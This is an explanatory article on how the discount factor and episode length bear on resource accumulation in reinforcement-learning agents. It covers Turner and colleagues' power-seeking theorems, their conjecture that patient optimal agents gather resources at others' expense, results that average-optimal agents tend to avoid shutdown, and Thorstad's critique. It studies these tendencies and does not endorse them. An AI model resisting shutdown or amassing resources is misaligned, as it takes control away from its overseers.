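# Discount factor and episode length as influences on resource accumulation in trained agents

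## The discount factor, episode length and resource accumulation defined

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error in a changing environment (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, *Reinforcement Learning*). The agent receives a number, the reward, at each step, and training pushes it towards behaviour that collects more reward over time. Two settings determine the period over which rewards count. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. The episode length, written H, is the number of steps the agent acts before the environment resets.

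AI safety researchers care about the discount factor γ and episode length because some argue that an agent that gives enough weight to the future should gather resources whatever its goal, since money, materials and energy help with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They proved that in certain environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and they conjectured that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents present. An experiment could train the same agent with short and long horizons and count what it gathers, but it can go wrong because several of the terms involved have more than one meaning.

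### States, actions, rewards and returns

Suppose a simulated forager lives on a grid. Its *state* is everything that matters for what happens next: where it stands, which bushes have ripe berries, and how much wood it carries. Its *actions* are to move, pick, chop or build. Its *reward* is 1 for each berry and 0 for everything else. Twenty pieces of wood make a basket, which doubles the yield of every bush from then on. Theorists model this setup as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the rewards.

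A *policy* is a rule that selects an action in each state, for example "chop until you hold twenty pieces of wood, then build". An *optimal policy* achieves the highest possible expected total reward for a given reward function and γ. A *trained policy* is the policy the learning algorithm produces, which may fall well short of the optimum.

The total that the agent maximises is the *return*. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two versions of it. For a task without a time limit, the return from step t is

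$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

where r is the reward at each step. For a task that stops after H steps, the sum stops too:

$$G_{t:H} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{H-t-1} r_{H-1}$$

The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards under its policy.

In endless tasks, γ has to be below 1, since otherwise a steady reward of 1 per step would add up to infinity. With γ below 1, it adds up to 1/(1−γ). Discounting also guarantees that the standard method of repeatedly updating value estimates converges, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists both benefits. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) observe in *Why wait?* that the field mostly treats γ as a setting chosen for computational convenience, so a published agent's γ of 0.99 rarely reflects a considered view of how patient the agent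 should be. For endless tasks at γ = 1, theorists instead use the average reward per step as the objective.

In the finite version the sum cannot diverge, so γ = 1 is allowed. Pardo and colleagues note that practitioners commonly keep γ below 1 anyway, to favour early rewards. Many training runs therefore have two limits on the future, and the tighter one has the larger effect. If H is 50, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the total weight on the episode's fifty rewards only from about 39.5 to 48.8. With no time limit, the same change would raise the total weight from 100 to 1,000.

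### What gamma does to a distant reward

A reward k steps away has weight γ^k. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where an agent that reaches a reward of 1 in 15 steps gets a discounted return of 0.86 and one that takes 17 steps gets 0.84. The effect is mild because the delays are short, but the choice of γ matters much more over 100 steps.

| γ | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Steps that carry half of the total weight | Steps that carry 99% of it |
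|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 10 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |

A reward 100 steps away must be about 38,000 times as large as an immediate one to count equally at γ = 0.9, but only about 10% larger at γ = 0.999.

The usual summary of discounting is the *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), the distance beyond which discounted rewards count for little, although between 35% and 37% of the total weight still lies beyond it for each γ in the table. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* instead uses the point at which half of the weight remains. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the reader choose the remaining fraction, and choosing 1% gives the last column of the table. None of these is the true horizon, but they all grow in proportion to 1/(1−γ), so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the horizon tenfold,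 while the larger step from 0.5 to 0.9 lengthens it fivefold.

The horizon is also measured in steps, not seconds. In Murphy's example, an agent acts every tenth of a second, so γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of two seconds. If the agent acted once a minute, the same γ would give a horizon of twenty minutes.

### A constant risk of ending, or a certain end

Murphy gives another, often more intuitive reading of γ, in which 1−γ is the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. Under this reading, the agent values later rewards as much as earlier ones, but the interaction may end before it can collect them.

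The two readings give the same expected return. Suppose the episode stops at a random step T, with probability (1−γ)γ^t of stopping at step t, as in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The probability that the episode is still running at step t is then γ^t. The agent receives a reward at step t only if the episode is still running, so the reward contributes γ^t times its size on average. The expected sum of undiscounted rewards therefore equals the discounted return.

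This equivalence holds only if the ending does not depend on what the agent does. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) gives an engine failure and a person shutting down a robot as examples of events that γ can represent. If γ alone represents the shutdown, no action can make it less likely. In Turner and colleagues' results, however, shutdowns are states of the environment that the agent reaches or avoids by its choices. An agent with γ = 0.99 faces a 1% risk of termination per step that it cannot change, and it may also face dangers it can avoid.

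A fixed episode length weights steps differently from a discount factor. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) sets out the general rule that each step's weight equals the probability that the episode lasts at least that long. With a fixed length H, that probability is 1 at every step up to H and 0 afterwards.

If γ = 0.99 is read as a 1% chance of the episode ending at each step, episodes last 100 steps on average, the same as with a fixed H of 100 and no discounting. With random endings, though, about one episode in ten is over within ten steps, and more than a third run past 100. The larger difference appears late in the episode. At step 90, an agent still running under random endings can expect another 100 steps, just as it could at the start, while an agent with a fixed ending has 10 left. Wood that takes 50 steps to produce a net gain is therefore as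 useful to the forager at step 90 as at step 0 if the ending is random, but worthless at step 90 if the ending is fixed. An optimal forager with a fixed ending should stop chopping at some point, which requires some way of telling how much time remains.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a widely used library of training environments, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. *Termination* is an end that belongs to the task, such as winning, crashing or dying, after which no further reward is available. *Truncation* is an end imposed from outside, usually by a time limit, though the task could have gone on. This matters because many algorithms use *bootstrapping*, which puts the agent's own estimate of a state's value in place of rewards it has not yet observed. That estimate should be zero after a termination, but after a truncation it should be the estimated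 value of the last state, since more reward was still available. In the paper's example of a race, if the finish line is a termination, the agent may as well cross it in a skid that would end in a crash a moment later, but if it is a truncation, the agent should drive as though the race continued.

The episode length H does not always limit how far ahead the agent's objective extends. Some runs reset every 200 steps only to give the agent varied experience, and an agent that bootstraps correctly at each reset can still give weight to rewards 1,000 steps away.

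### Three things "accumulation" can mean

Resource accumulation can mean taking from a common pool, as when several agents fish the same lake or mine the same seam. The natural measure is how much one agent removes, or how little it leaves for the others. The last part of Turner and colleagues' conjecture, about losses to other agents, is closest to this sense. It isn't obvious that patience increases this kind of taking. An agent alone on the lake that values next year's catch has reason to leave fish to breed, but that reason weakens if rivals will take whatever it leaves.

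**Holding a stock.** Tannira and Bettencourt work with a stock that grows at a rate depending on its size and shrinks as the agent consumes it. Their examples are capital, body mass and a natural resource still in the ground. Holding a resource can be very different from taking it, since an owner of oil keeps a large stock by not extracting it.

Resource accumulation in the strict sense means building up a stock of something that yields no reward by itself but increases the reward the agent can obtain later. The forager's wood qualifies, but its berries do not, because each berry gives a reward immediately. If a forager with a higher γ chops more wood, that is relevant to accumulation, whereas picking more berries shows only that it has become better at its task.

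Resource accumulation can also mean having many reachable options. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their formal measure, POWER, averages how well an optimal agent could do from a given state over many possible reward functions. An agent at a junction with three open doors has more power in this sense than one in a dead end, even if it carries nothing. Stocks of resources and options often go together (money is Turner and colleagues' own example of power), but a stock of twenty pieces of wood opens no options in a world with nothing to build.

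The proofs concern options rather than resources, which are the subject of the conjecture. Most experiments would also measure resources, because counting wood is much easier than averaging over every reward function the agent might have had. The link between resources and options is plausible in any environment where an agent can use resources to gain options, but it has to be checked for each environment.

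### Caring about the future and foreseeing it

"Farsighted" is also ambiguous. In ordinary speech, a farsighted person both cares about the distant future and anticipates it. The discount factor determines only how much weight future reward gets.

A forager with a discount factor of γ = 0.999 gives a berry 500 steps away a weight of 0.61. But if it has never built a basket, its value estimates don't connect wood with berries, and it may walk past every tree. A forager with γ = 0.5 and a perfect simulator of its world can predict exactly how many berries a basket would yield, but it won't build one, because it gives a berry 20 steps away a weight of about one in a million.

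Turner and colleagues' theorems assume an agent that follows an optimal policy, which amounts to perfect foresight, and they vary only the discount factor γ. A trained agent has only the foresight it gains from experience or from a search that looks a limited number of steps ahead. An agent whose episodes last 50 steps never experiences what a stock is worth at step 200, however much weight γ gives to that step. Raising the episode length H can therefore change what the agent is able to learn as well as what it is trying to maximise.

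An agent that can't work out which route leads to its goal may do well to collect resources that are useful on any route. So a large stockpile is not by itself evidence that the agent gives great weight to the distant future.

### The question

Researchers can use a *horizon sweep* to test whether raising γ or H makes trained agents gather more resources. The sweep is a set of training runs that are identical except for γ, H or both, with a count of the stock in each.

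It is harder to say whether a rising count would confirm the theory. If the designer of the forager's world included a basket whose benefit comes late, it would be unsurprising for more patient foragers to chop more wood. The theory concerns what is optimal under *most* reward functions, and one reward function with a built-in delayed benefit hardly tests that. A flat count would be just as ambiguous, because the agents may simply have failed to learn what wood is for. Turner and colleagues restrict their results to optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes, and they say only that they expect the main conclusions to carry over to learned policies. It is also not obvious that the theorems imply a steady rise with γ.

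## What the power-seeking theorems prove at each discount factor

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues prove that when one action leaves an agent with more options than another, the first action tends to be optimal for more reward functions. They prove this at every γ under a demanding condition, and only at γ = 1 under a much looser one. Their claim about resources is a conjecture in the discussion, not a theorem.

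### Options and POWER

Turner and colleagues remove the rewards from a Markov decision process, leaving the states, the actions and the rules for moving between states. They can then ask which behaviour is optimal across many reward functions in the same environment. They compare this to travel. Someone who has to reach a randomly chosen point on Earth as fast as possible should probably start by driving to the nearest airport, because of how roads and flights are arranged rather than because of the traveller's tastes. *Instrumental convergence* means that the same action is optimal for a wide range of goals.

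The theorems compare options using *visit distributions*, which record how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. An agent that starts in state 1, moves to state 2 and then stays in state 3 forever has a visit distribution of 1 for state 1, γ for state 2 and γ²/(1−γ) for state 3. Multiplying each state's visits by its reward and summing gives the value of the policy. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore describes everything the agent can do from there, whatever its reward function.

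POWER summarises that list in one number:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here V* is the value of state s under an optimal policy for reward function R, and the average runs over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front keeps POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random draw between 0 and 1, a state from which the agent has no choices has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which it can go directly to any one of n places and stay there has a POWER of n/(n+1), the average value of the highest of n draws.

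In his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, rewrites POWER in a form that makes the role of γ easier to see:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,m_t$$

where m_t is the reward that an optimal agent collects t steps later, averaged over reward functions. The weights add up to 1, so POWER is a weighted average over time. Raising γ moves weight from early steps to late ones. It can also change which policy is optimal, and so change the m_t themselves. At γ = 0 only the next step counts, and POWER is the average reward of the best state the agent can reach immediately.

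### POWER need not grow with γ

It would be natural to assume that a more patient agent gets more POWER out of any given state. Turner and colleagues include a small example where the opposite happens. With uniform rewards, one state has a POWER of

$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}}{1+\gamma}$$

which falls from 0.67 at γ = 0 to 0.58 at γ = 1. A hub that opens onto two side rooms, each of which leads only back to the hub, has exactly this value. At every odd step the agent picks the better of two rooms, worth 2/3 on average. At every even step it has to return to the hub, worth 1/2. An impatient agent in the hub counts almost nothing except the choice it is about to make, while a patient one also counts the forced returns.

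*Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, an early draft, compares two states whose ranking by POWER depends on γ. From the first state, the agent can go straight to either of two end states and stay there. From the second, it must wait one step before choosing among three end states. The first state has a POWER of 2/3 and the second has a POWER of 1/2 + γ/4, so the second is higher only when γ is above 2/3.

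| γ | Hub with two side rooms | Side room | One-step wait, then three ends | Two ends at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.556 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.588 | 0.579 | 0.725 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.750 | 0.667 |

The hub and its side rooms have the same POWER at γ = 1. Turner proves in the thesis that this is true of all states in any environment where every state can reach every other state. The agent's starting state doesn't matter, because the agent can always get to the states it prefers, and the time it spends getting there doesn't affect its long-run average reward.

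Turner and colleagues show that two states that can each reach the other in one step differ in POWER by at most (1−γ)/γ. This bound makes it harder to derive resource accumulation from POWER. If the forager of the previous section can take a piece of wood from a pile, or put one back, in a single step, then having no wood and having twenty pieces are twenty steps apart. These two states differ in POWER by at most about 0.20 at γ = 0.99 and 0.02 at γ = 0.999. The forager may still want the wood, because POWER is a per-step average, and a gap of 0.02 at γ = 0.999 corresponds to 20 units of total discounted reward. But a large advantage in POWER that lasts as γ approaches 1 requires something irreversible, such as a rival burning the pile or a permanent shutdown of the agent.

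### What "most reward functions" means

The word "most" has a technical meaning here, and it is weaker than it sounds. Take any reward function and shuffle it, so that the same rewards go to different states. The set of all these shuffled versions is the *orbit* of the reward function. An action a tends to be optimal over an action b if, in every orbit, at least as many versions favour a as favour b. (Turner and colleagues state this for probability distributions over reward functions, and a single reward function is the simplest case.)

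For example, suppose an agent can end up in one of three states (shutdown, the workshop or the garden), with rewards of 5, 1 and 0 respectively. These rewards can be assigned to the states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 5 in two of them, so staying on is optimal in the other four, even though shutting down is optimal under the original rewards.

This definition requires no assumption about how likely each goal is, because the inequality holds for any starting reward function. However, a bare majority, or even an exact tie, satisfies the definition. It also doesn't give the probability that an agent trained on a particular reward will behave in the way described.

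In the early draft, Turner and colleagues assume that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, and "most" means an actual share of the reward functions. In a small grid world from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, they show that 10/11 of reward functions have optimal policies that avoid one particular end state, in the limit as γ approaches 1. The final paper covers far more kinds of reward distribution but does not give such exact fractions.

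### Results that hold at every γ

| γ | Result | What it compares | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Proposition 6.6 | POWER of two states | One state's visit distributions contain a relabelled copy of the other's |
| 0 to 1 | Proposition 6.9 | POWER and optimality of two actions | The same, plus limits on which other actions lead to the same places |
| Close to 1 | Lemma 5.3 | POWER of two states | A strict difference at γ = 1 |
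| 1 | Proposition 6.12 | POWER of two states | A relabelled copy of the long-run patterns only |
| 1 | Theorem 6.13 | Optimality of two sets of long-run patterns | The same, plus no states in common with the remaining patterns |
| 1 | Corollary 6.14 | Settling in one given state against doing anything else | At least one other state in which the agent can settle |
| Close to 1 | Accumulation of resources | Optimal policies | Conjecture, no proof |

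Turner and colleagues illustrate the results that hold for every γ with an agent that has three moves from its starting point. It can enter a room on the right, enter a room on the left, or shut down for good. The right-hand room has two connected places, and the agent can stay in either. The left-hand room has the same layout, but the agent can stay in only one of the places. After shutting down, the agent can only remain shut down. It can do the equivalent in the left-hand room if the states are relabeled, and it can do everything on the right that it can do on the left.

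Proposition 6.6 shows that, at every γ, the right-hand room has at least as much POWER as the left for most reward functions, and the left has at least as much as shutdown. Proposition 6.9 gives the equivalent result for actions. Moving towards the larger set of options seeks more POWER, meaning that the next state has more of it on average. This move also tends to be optimal.

The condition is strict because the copy has to match step by step. If the better option starts one step late, the relabelling fails, because an agent that has to wait cannot reproduce the path of one that doesn't. The ranking can then depend on γ. For example, the waiting state with three ends has more POWER than its rival at γ = 0.9 but less at γ = 0.5.

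Collecting resources nearly always takes time, so Proposition 6.9 will cover few cases of it. The familiar informal argument that an agent with resources can do everything it could do without them, and more, holds only if collecting them takes no time. Under the draft's formula for compulsory delays, with uniform rewards, an agent that must pass through ℓ steps without any choice has a POWER of (1−γ^ℓ)/2 plus γ^ℓ times the POWER it has afterwards. Suppose the forager can either settle in one of two places now or chop for twenty steps without stopping and then settle in any of ten places. Chopping gives it less POWER than not chopping at γ = 0.95 (0.65 against 0.67) and much more at γ = 0.99 (0.83 against 0.67). The two options give equal POWER near γ = 0.956.

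Even where Proposition 6.9 applies, it gives only the direction of the tendency at each γ, not whether the tendency gets stronger as γ rises, which is what a horizon sweep would measure. Turner's thesis gives an exact answer for one small example, in which the agent chooses between a state where it stays for good and a corridor that leads, one step later, to a choice of two final states. With uniform rewards, the corridor, which leaves the agent more options, is optimal with probability (3+γ)/6. This probability rises steadily but modestly with γ, from 0.5 at γ = 0 to 0.65 at γ = 0.9 and 0.67 at γ = 1.

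### Results at γ = 1

At γ = 1 the agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless future, so only the pattern of behaviour it finally settles into matters. Turner and colleagues describe each pattern by a *recurrent state distribution*, the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. The relabelling condition then applies only to these shares, so delays such as the steps spent chopping no longer break it, however long they are.

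Under this looser condition, Proposition 6.12 ranks states by POWER, and Theorem 6.13 shows that average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run patterns. By Corollary 6.14, average-optimal policies tend not to settle in any given state that the agent can never leave, provided there is at least one other place to settle. Since modellers often represent shutdown as such a state, the corollary implies that average-optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. Finite episodes raise the question of whether the end of a training episode also counts as such a state. In the draft's everyday examples of the same idea, under most reward functions, an optimal tic-tac-toe player drags the game out and an optimal Pac-Man player stays alive.

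Practitioners rarely train an agent on an endless task at exactly γ = 1, so it matters how far below 1 these results hold. Lemma 5.3 shows that POWER changes continuously with γ from 0 to 1, so if one state has strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also has more at every γ above some threshold below 1. The lemma doesn't give the threshold, which is 2/3 in the waiting example and about 0.956 for the chopping forager. With longer delays or smaller differences, it can be arbitrarily close to 1.

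The lemma covers POWER but not the probability that an action is optimal. That probability is harder to analyze, partly because the optimal policy changes at different values of γ for different reward functions. In an example from the draft, the agent can take a reward of size r at the next step or a reward of 1 at the step after. It should wait if γ is above r, so if r is 0.999, an agent with γ = 0.99 still takes the smaller reward. No γ below 1 is high enough for every reward function to have reached its final optimal policy. For independent, identically distributed rewards, Turner and colleagues prove in the draft that each path's probability of being optimal approaches a limit as γ approaches 1, so a strict ranking in the limit also holds for γ close enough to 1. Theorem 6.13 covers a much wider class of distributions, and for those Lemma 5.3 does not show that a ranking in the limit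 also holds for γ near 1.

### More POWER is not always optimal

An action can lead to more POWER and still be optimal for fewer reward functions, as Turner and colleagues show with an example in an appendix. An agent can go north, to a state from which it can reach three long-run outcomes, or north-east, to a state from which it can reach only two of those three. At γ = 1 and with uniform rewards, the northern state has a POWER of 3/4 and the north-eastern state 2/3, so going north seeks more POWER. But going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions, while going north-east is optimal for two thirds.

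Going north is worthwhile only if the extra outcome is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise it is a detour, because the agent can head directly for the best outcome. POWER is an average over goals, but an agent that already has a goal doesn't benefit from options that don't serve it. Holding a large general-purpose stock can be a detour in the same way. A forager that is rewarded only for sitting by the river has no use for wood, even if wood would let it do ten other things.

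Researchers have computed maps of POWER for small grid worlds, but a map of POWER alone isn't enough to predict where optimal agents will go.

### Optimal policy shifts

The early draft deals more directly with changes in γ. Turner and colleagues define an *optimal policy shift* as a change in the set of optimal policies as γ varies and the reward function stays fixed. Shifts are possible only where the agent can face a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Each reward function has finitely many shifts, and the ranking of any two paths can reverse at most 2n−2 times, where n is the number of states. The set of optimal policies for each reward function therefore stops changing above some value of γ. The policies in that final set are *Blackwell optimal*, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that they exist.

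The limit of 2n−2 allows two paths to switch rank more than once, so an agent could in theory accumulate resources at a moderate γ, stop at a higher γ and start again at one higher still. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the true limit is n−1, which would still allow this pattern in all but the smallest environments. The theory does not predict that it will occur, but a sweep with only two values of γ could miss it.

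The draft also contains a theorem that instrumental convergence exists in a deterministic environment if and only if some path's probability of being optimal changes with γ. At γ = 0 there is no instrumental convergence, because each next state is as likely as any other to have the highest reward. The theorem would strongly link the theory to a horizon sweep, but in the thesis Turner proves only one direction, for deterministic environments where every path is the unique optimum for some reward function. He lists the more general claim as a conjecture. He also shows that the argument fails with random transitions, where some actions can be more likely to be optimal even when γ is close to 0. A probability that changes with γ can also fall as well as rise, as in the corridor example, where the chance that the single end state is optimal falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

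### The accumulation conjecture

In the draft, Turner and colleagues say they believe Blackwell optimal agents tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents. In the final version, they conjecture that optimal policies tend to do this when γ is close to 1. They present both statements as extrapolations.

The theorems are further from the conjecture than they first appear. The results for every γ need a copy that matches step by step, and the time spent gathering resources can break that match. The results at γ = 1 ignore time, but they compare final patterns, and if the agent can always replace a lost stock, its POWER at γ = 1 is the same with or without one. These results can therefore favor holding a resource only if its loss is permanent or if it protects the agent against something permanent, such as shutdown. Other agents make permanent losses more likely, since whatever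 a rival takes may never be recovered. But the theorems concern a single agent and can include others only as fixed features of the environment, so they don't cover the part of the conjecture about harm to others.

The conjecture is still plausible. Many resources run out, and it's easy to think of environments where an agent that gathers early can do things that a latecomer can't. But a sweep could find no accumulation at all without contradicting any theorem.

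### Thorstad's objections

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a detailed philosophical criticism of these results. It targets the argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity, which requires much more than accumulation. Thorstad argues that even if power would help with a wide range of goals, it does not follow that agents will pursue it, since agents have several goals and don't sacrifice all the others to one. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it. Even if agents did pursue power, they might not pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently, as the argument for catastrophe requires.

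Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues prove a result about avoiding shutdown, then move to a claim about resources without much argument. Drawing on work by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, he adds that disempowering humans could itself close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. This challenges the assumption that an agent must take as much as possible to keep its options open. Appealing directly to POWER also faces an objection, because POWER is only the ability to achieve goals of any kind, and even an agent that wants to save whales has reason to seek it.

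Thorstad seems right on the logic, and Turner and colleagues concede much of the point by calling the claim a conjecture. Their best reply is that power-seeking looks optimal for ordinary goals as well as random ones. They mention rewarding an agent each time it cleans a room, makes coffee or creates a vaccine, none of which a deactivated agent can do. This is a good reason to expect optimal agents with such goals to resist shutdown, but a weaker reason to expect them to stockpile resources, because making coffee requires only a limited supply of beans.

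One of Thorstad's objections replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any of its states but can never leave, and it does nothing there except harmless internal activity such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in the other rooms. By Proposition 6.9, entering Dreamland then tends to be optimal at every γ. Either most agents would enter Dreamland, which gives us an easy way to make them safe, or a sophisticated agent would regard its states as much the same, which means that counting states is not a good guide to behaviour.

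Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer, and it is hard to avoid. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in the draft that sufficiently tailored distributions of reward could make any part of an environment attractive, and Dreamland shows that a tailored list of states can do the same. A defender can reply that a count is informative only over states that a reward function could plausibly treat differently. Real tasks reward clean rooms and rarely reward one dream over another. This reply is reasonable, but deciding which states a trained agent could come to value differently requires facts about training that the theorems leave out.

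Dreamland also shows the difference between POWER and resources more clearly than any example in the original paper. POWER is at its maximum when an agent can reach every state in one step and stay in any of them, and a large Dreamland comes close to that. Yet the agent in Dreamland holds no resources, takes none from anyone and cannot affect the outside world.

Thorstad's remaining objection is to the shuffling itself. If an agent's values favour shutdown, most shuffled versions of those values favour something else, but the agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad takes the intended point to be that the agent could easily have ended up with one of the shuffled versions, and he doubts this. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it is no accident that these values aren't swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to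 her would greatly increase the number of shuffles that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

There are two replies to Thorstad's objection. Turner and colleagues argue that if most reward functions make power-seeking optimal, designers need a specific reason to think that theirs does not. This claim survives the objection, but it is modest, and a well-chosen training environment might supply the reason. Turner's thesis makes a more ambitious reply. It extends the results from optimal policies to a broad class of decision procedures that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing their parameters, and argues that useful training processes often belong to this class. Whether real training redirects agents as evenly as shuffling rewards does is an empirical question. In a small simulated world, though, an experimenter can shuffle the rewards, train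 an agent on each version, and measure the share of agents that accumulate resources.

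## When a more patient agent should accumulate resources

Turner and colleagues' theorems concern most reward functions, but a training run uses only one. For a given reward function, we can find with a few lines of algebra the γ at which building up a stock of resources becomes optimal, and whether the stock then jumps or grows gradually as γ rises. We assume for now that the task never ends, since a fixed end date changes the answers.

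### A machine that costs 20 units

Suppose an agent holds 20 units of a good, and its reward at each step is the number of units it consumes. It can consume all 20 now, or spend them on a machine that produces 1 unit at every later step forever. The machine itself gives no reward, so buying it is accumulation in the strict sense.

Consuming the units now gives a return of 20. Buying the machine gives nothing now and 1 unit at each step after that, which is worth

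$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \cdots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Buying is better if γ/(1−γ) is greater than 20, or equivalently if γ is above 20/21 (about 0.952). At that threshold the effective horizon is 21 steps, one more than the 20 steps the machine needs to earn back its price.

At γ = 0.95 the machine's output is worth 19 units, so buying it loses 1 unit. The output is worth 24 units at γ = 0.96 and 999 at γ = 0.999, so the gain from buying rises from 4 units to 979, but the agent still owns one machine. Accumulation changes only between γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.96, so a sweep from 0.9 to 0.95 or from 0.96 to 0.999 should show no change.

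The forager's basket works in a similar way, except that the forager gives up reward gradually. Suppose it can pick one berry per step, or chop wood for 20 steps and then pick two berries per step forever. Chopping gives a return of 2γ²⁰/(1−γ), against 1/(1−γ) for picking from the start, so chopping is better only if γ is above 0.966. The forager gives up 20 berries for the basket, just as the agent gives up 20 units for the machine, but the benefit starts 20 steps later, and the effective horizon has to be about 29 steps instead of 21.

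Wear also raises the threshold for γ. If the machine has a 1% chance of breaking after each unit it produces, its output is worth γ/(1−0.99γ), and the agent should buy it only if γ is above 0.962. With a 5% chance of breaking, the machine produces 20 units on average, so no γ below 1 makes it worth its price. A designer can therefore remove the effect of patience by adding enough wear, without changing γ.

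### When to wait and when to act

Tannira and Bettencourt reduce choices of this kind to one rule, which is to wait while the reward grows faster than the agent discounts it and act when the two rates become equal. With discrete steps, the reward has to grow by a factor of more than 1/γ per step to justify waiting, or about 11% per step at γ = 0.9, 1% at γ = 0.99 and 0.1% at γ = 0.999.

For an investment that costs Δ now and pays D at every later step, the rule becomes

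$$\ln\left(1 + \frac{D}{\Delta}\right) > -\ln\gamma$$

The machine has D = 1 and Δ = 20, which gives the threshold of 20/21 again. Tannira and Bettencourt derive a version of this threshold for an agent that gives up reward to get information. Suppose a safe option gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and an untested option has a 10% chance of giving 1 per step and otherwise gives nothing. Trying the untested option once gives up 0.4 in expected reward and brings an expected gain of 0.05 at each later step, so it is worthwhile if γ is above 8/9, or about 0.889. A more patient agent should explore more as well as invest more. In a sweep, some of the extra wood at high γ could come from wider exploration.

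If a reward grows by the same percentage at every step, the rule produces a threshold, and the agent should either take the reward immediately or wait forever, depending on γ. There is no such threshold if a pile grows by one unit per step and the agent can collect it only once. The pile's percentage growth falls as it gets larger, so waiting eventually stops being worthwhile. Tannira and Bettencourt show that the best time to collect is one divided by the discount rate, or roughly the effective horizon, so the size of the stock rises smoothly with γ.

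### A growing stock with diminishing reward

Most economic models let the agent consume part of its stock at every step and invest the rest, so it faces the wait-or-act choice for each unit. Let k be the stock at step j, x the amount the agent consumes, F(x) the reward for consuming it, and h the function that turns the remaining stock into the next step's stock.

Suppose the agent consumes one unit less now. It loses F′(x) of reward, where the prime means the change in reward per extra unit. At the next step it has h′ more units, each worth F′ at the new level of consumption, and γ discounts that reward once. If the plan is optimal, the agent can't gain by moving a unit in either direction, so the loss and the gain must be equal:

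$$F'(x_j) = \gamma\, h'(k_j - x_j)\, F'(x_{j+1})$$

Economists call this an Euler equation. It is the wait-or-act rule for an agent that is always indifferent between waiting and acting, because each additional unit consumed at a given time is worth less than the one before.

Tannira and Bettencourt solve a simple case in which the unconsumed stock grows by a factor A at each step and the reward is the logarithm of consumption. With a logarithm, an extra unit matters less the more the agent already consumes, and F′(x) = 1/x. The Euler equation then gives

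$$x_{j+1} = \gamma A\, x_j$$

so consumption changes by a factor γA at each step. Now suppose the agent consumes a fixed share c of its stock. The stock, and with it consumption, then changes by a factor of A(1−c) at each step. Setting this equal to γA gives c = 1−γ. The agent consumes 10% of its stock per step at γ = 0.9, 1% at γ = 0.99 and 0.1% at γ = 0.999.

The share does not depend on the growth factor A. Faster growth makes saving more productive, but it also makes the agent richer later, so an extra unit is worth less to it then. With a logarithmic reward, these two effects cancel exactly.

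If A is 1.05, the stock returns 5% per step, the same as the machine. An agent that starts with 100 units should then behave as follows.

| γ | Share consumed per step | Change in stock per step | Stock after 50 steps | Best plan if reward equals consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | −5.5% | 6 | Consume everything now |
| 0.95 | 5% | −0.25% | 88 | Consume everything now |
| 0.96 | 4% | +0.8% | 149 | Keep postponing |
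| 0.99 | 1% | +3.95% | 694 | Keep postponing |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | +4.9% | 1,091 | Keep postponing |

In the logarithmic case, the stock shrinks over time when the discount factor is below 20/21 and grows when it is above. The stock after 50 steps rises gradually with the discount factor across the whole range, without the jump at 20/21 seen in the machine case. The machine and the logarithmic stock have the same return, so this difference comes from the shape of the reward and from whether the agent can divide the investment.

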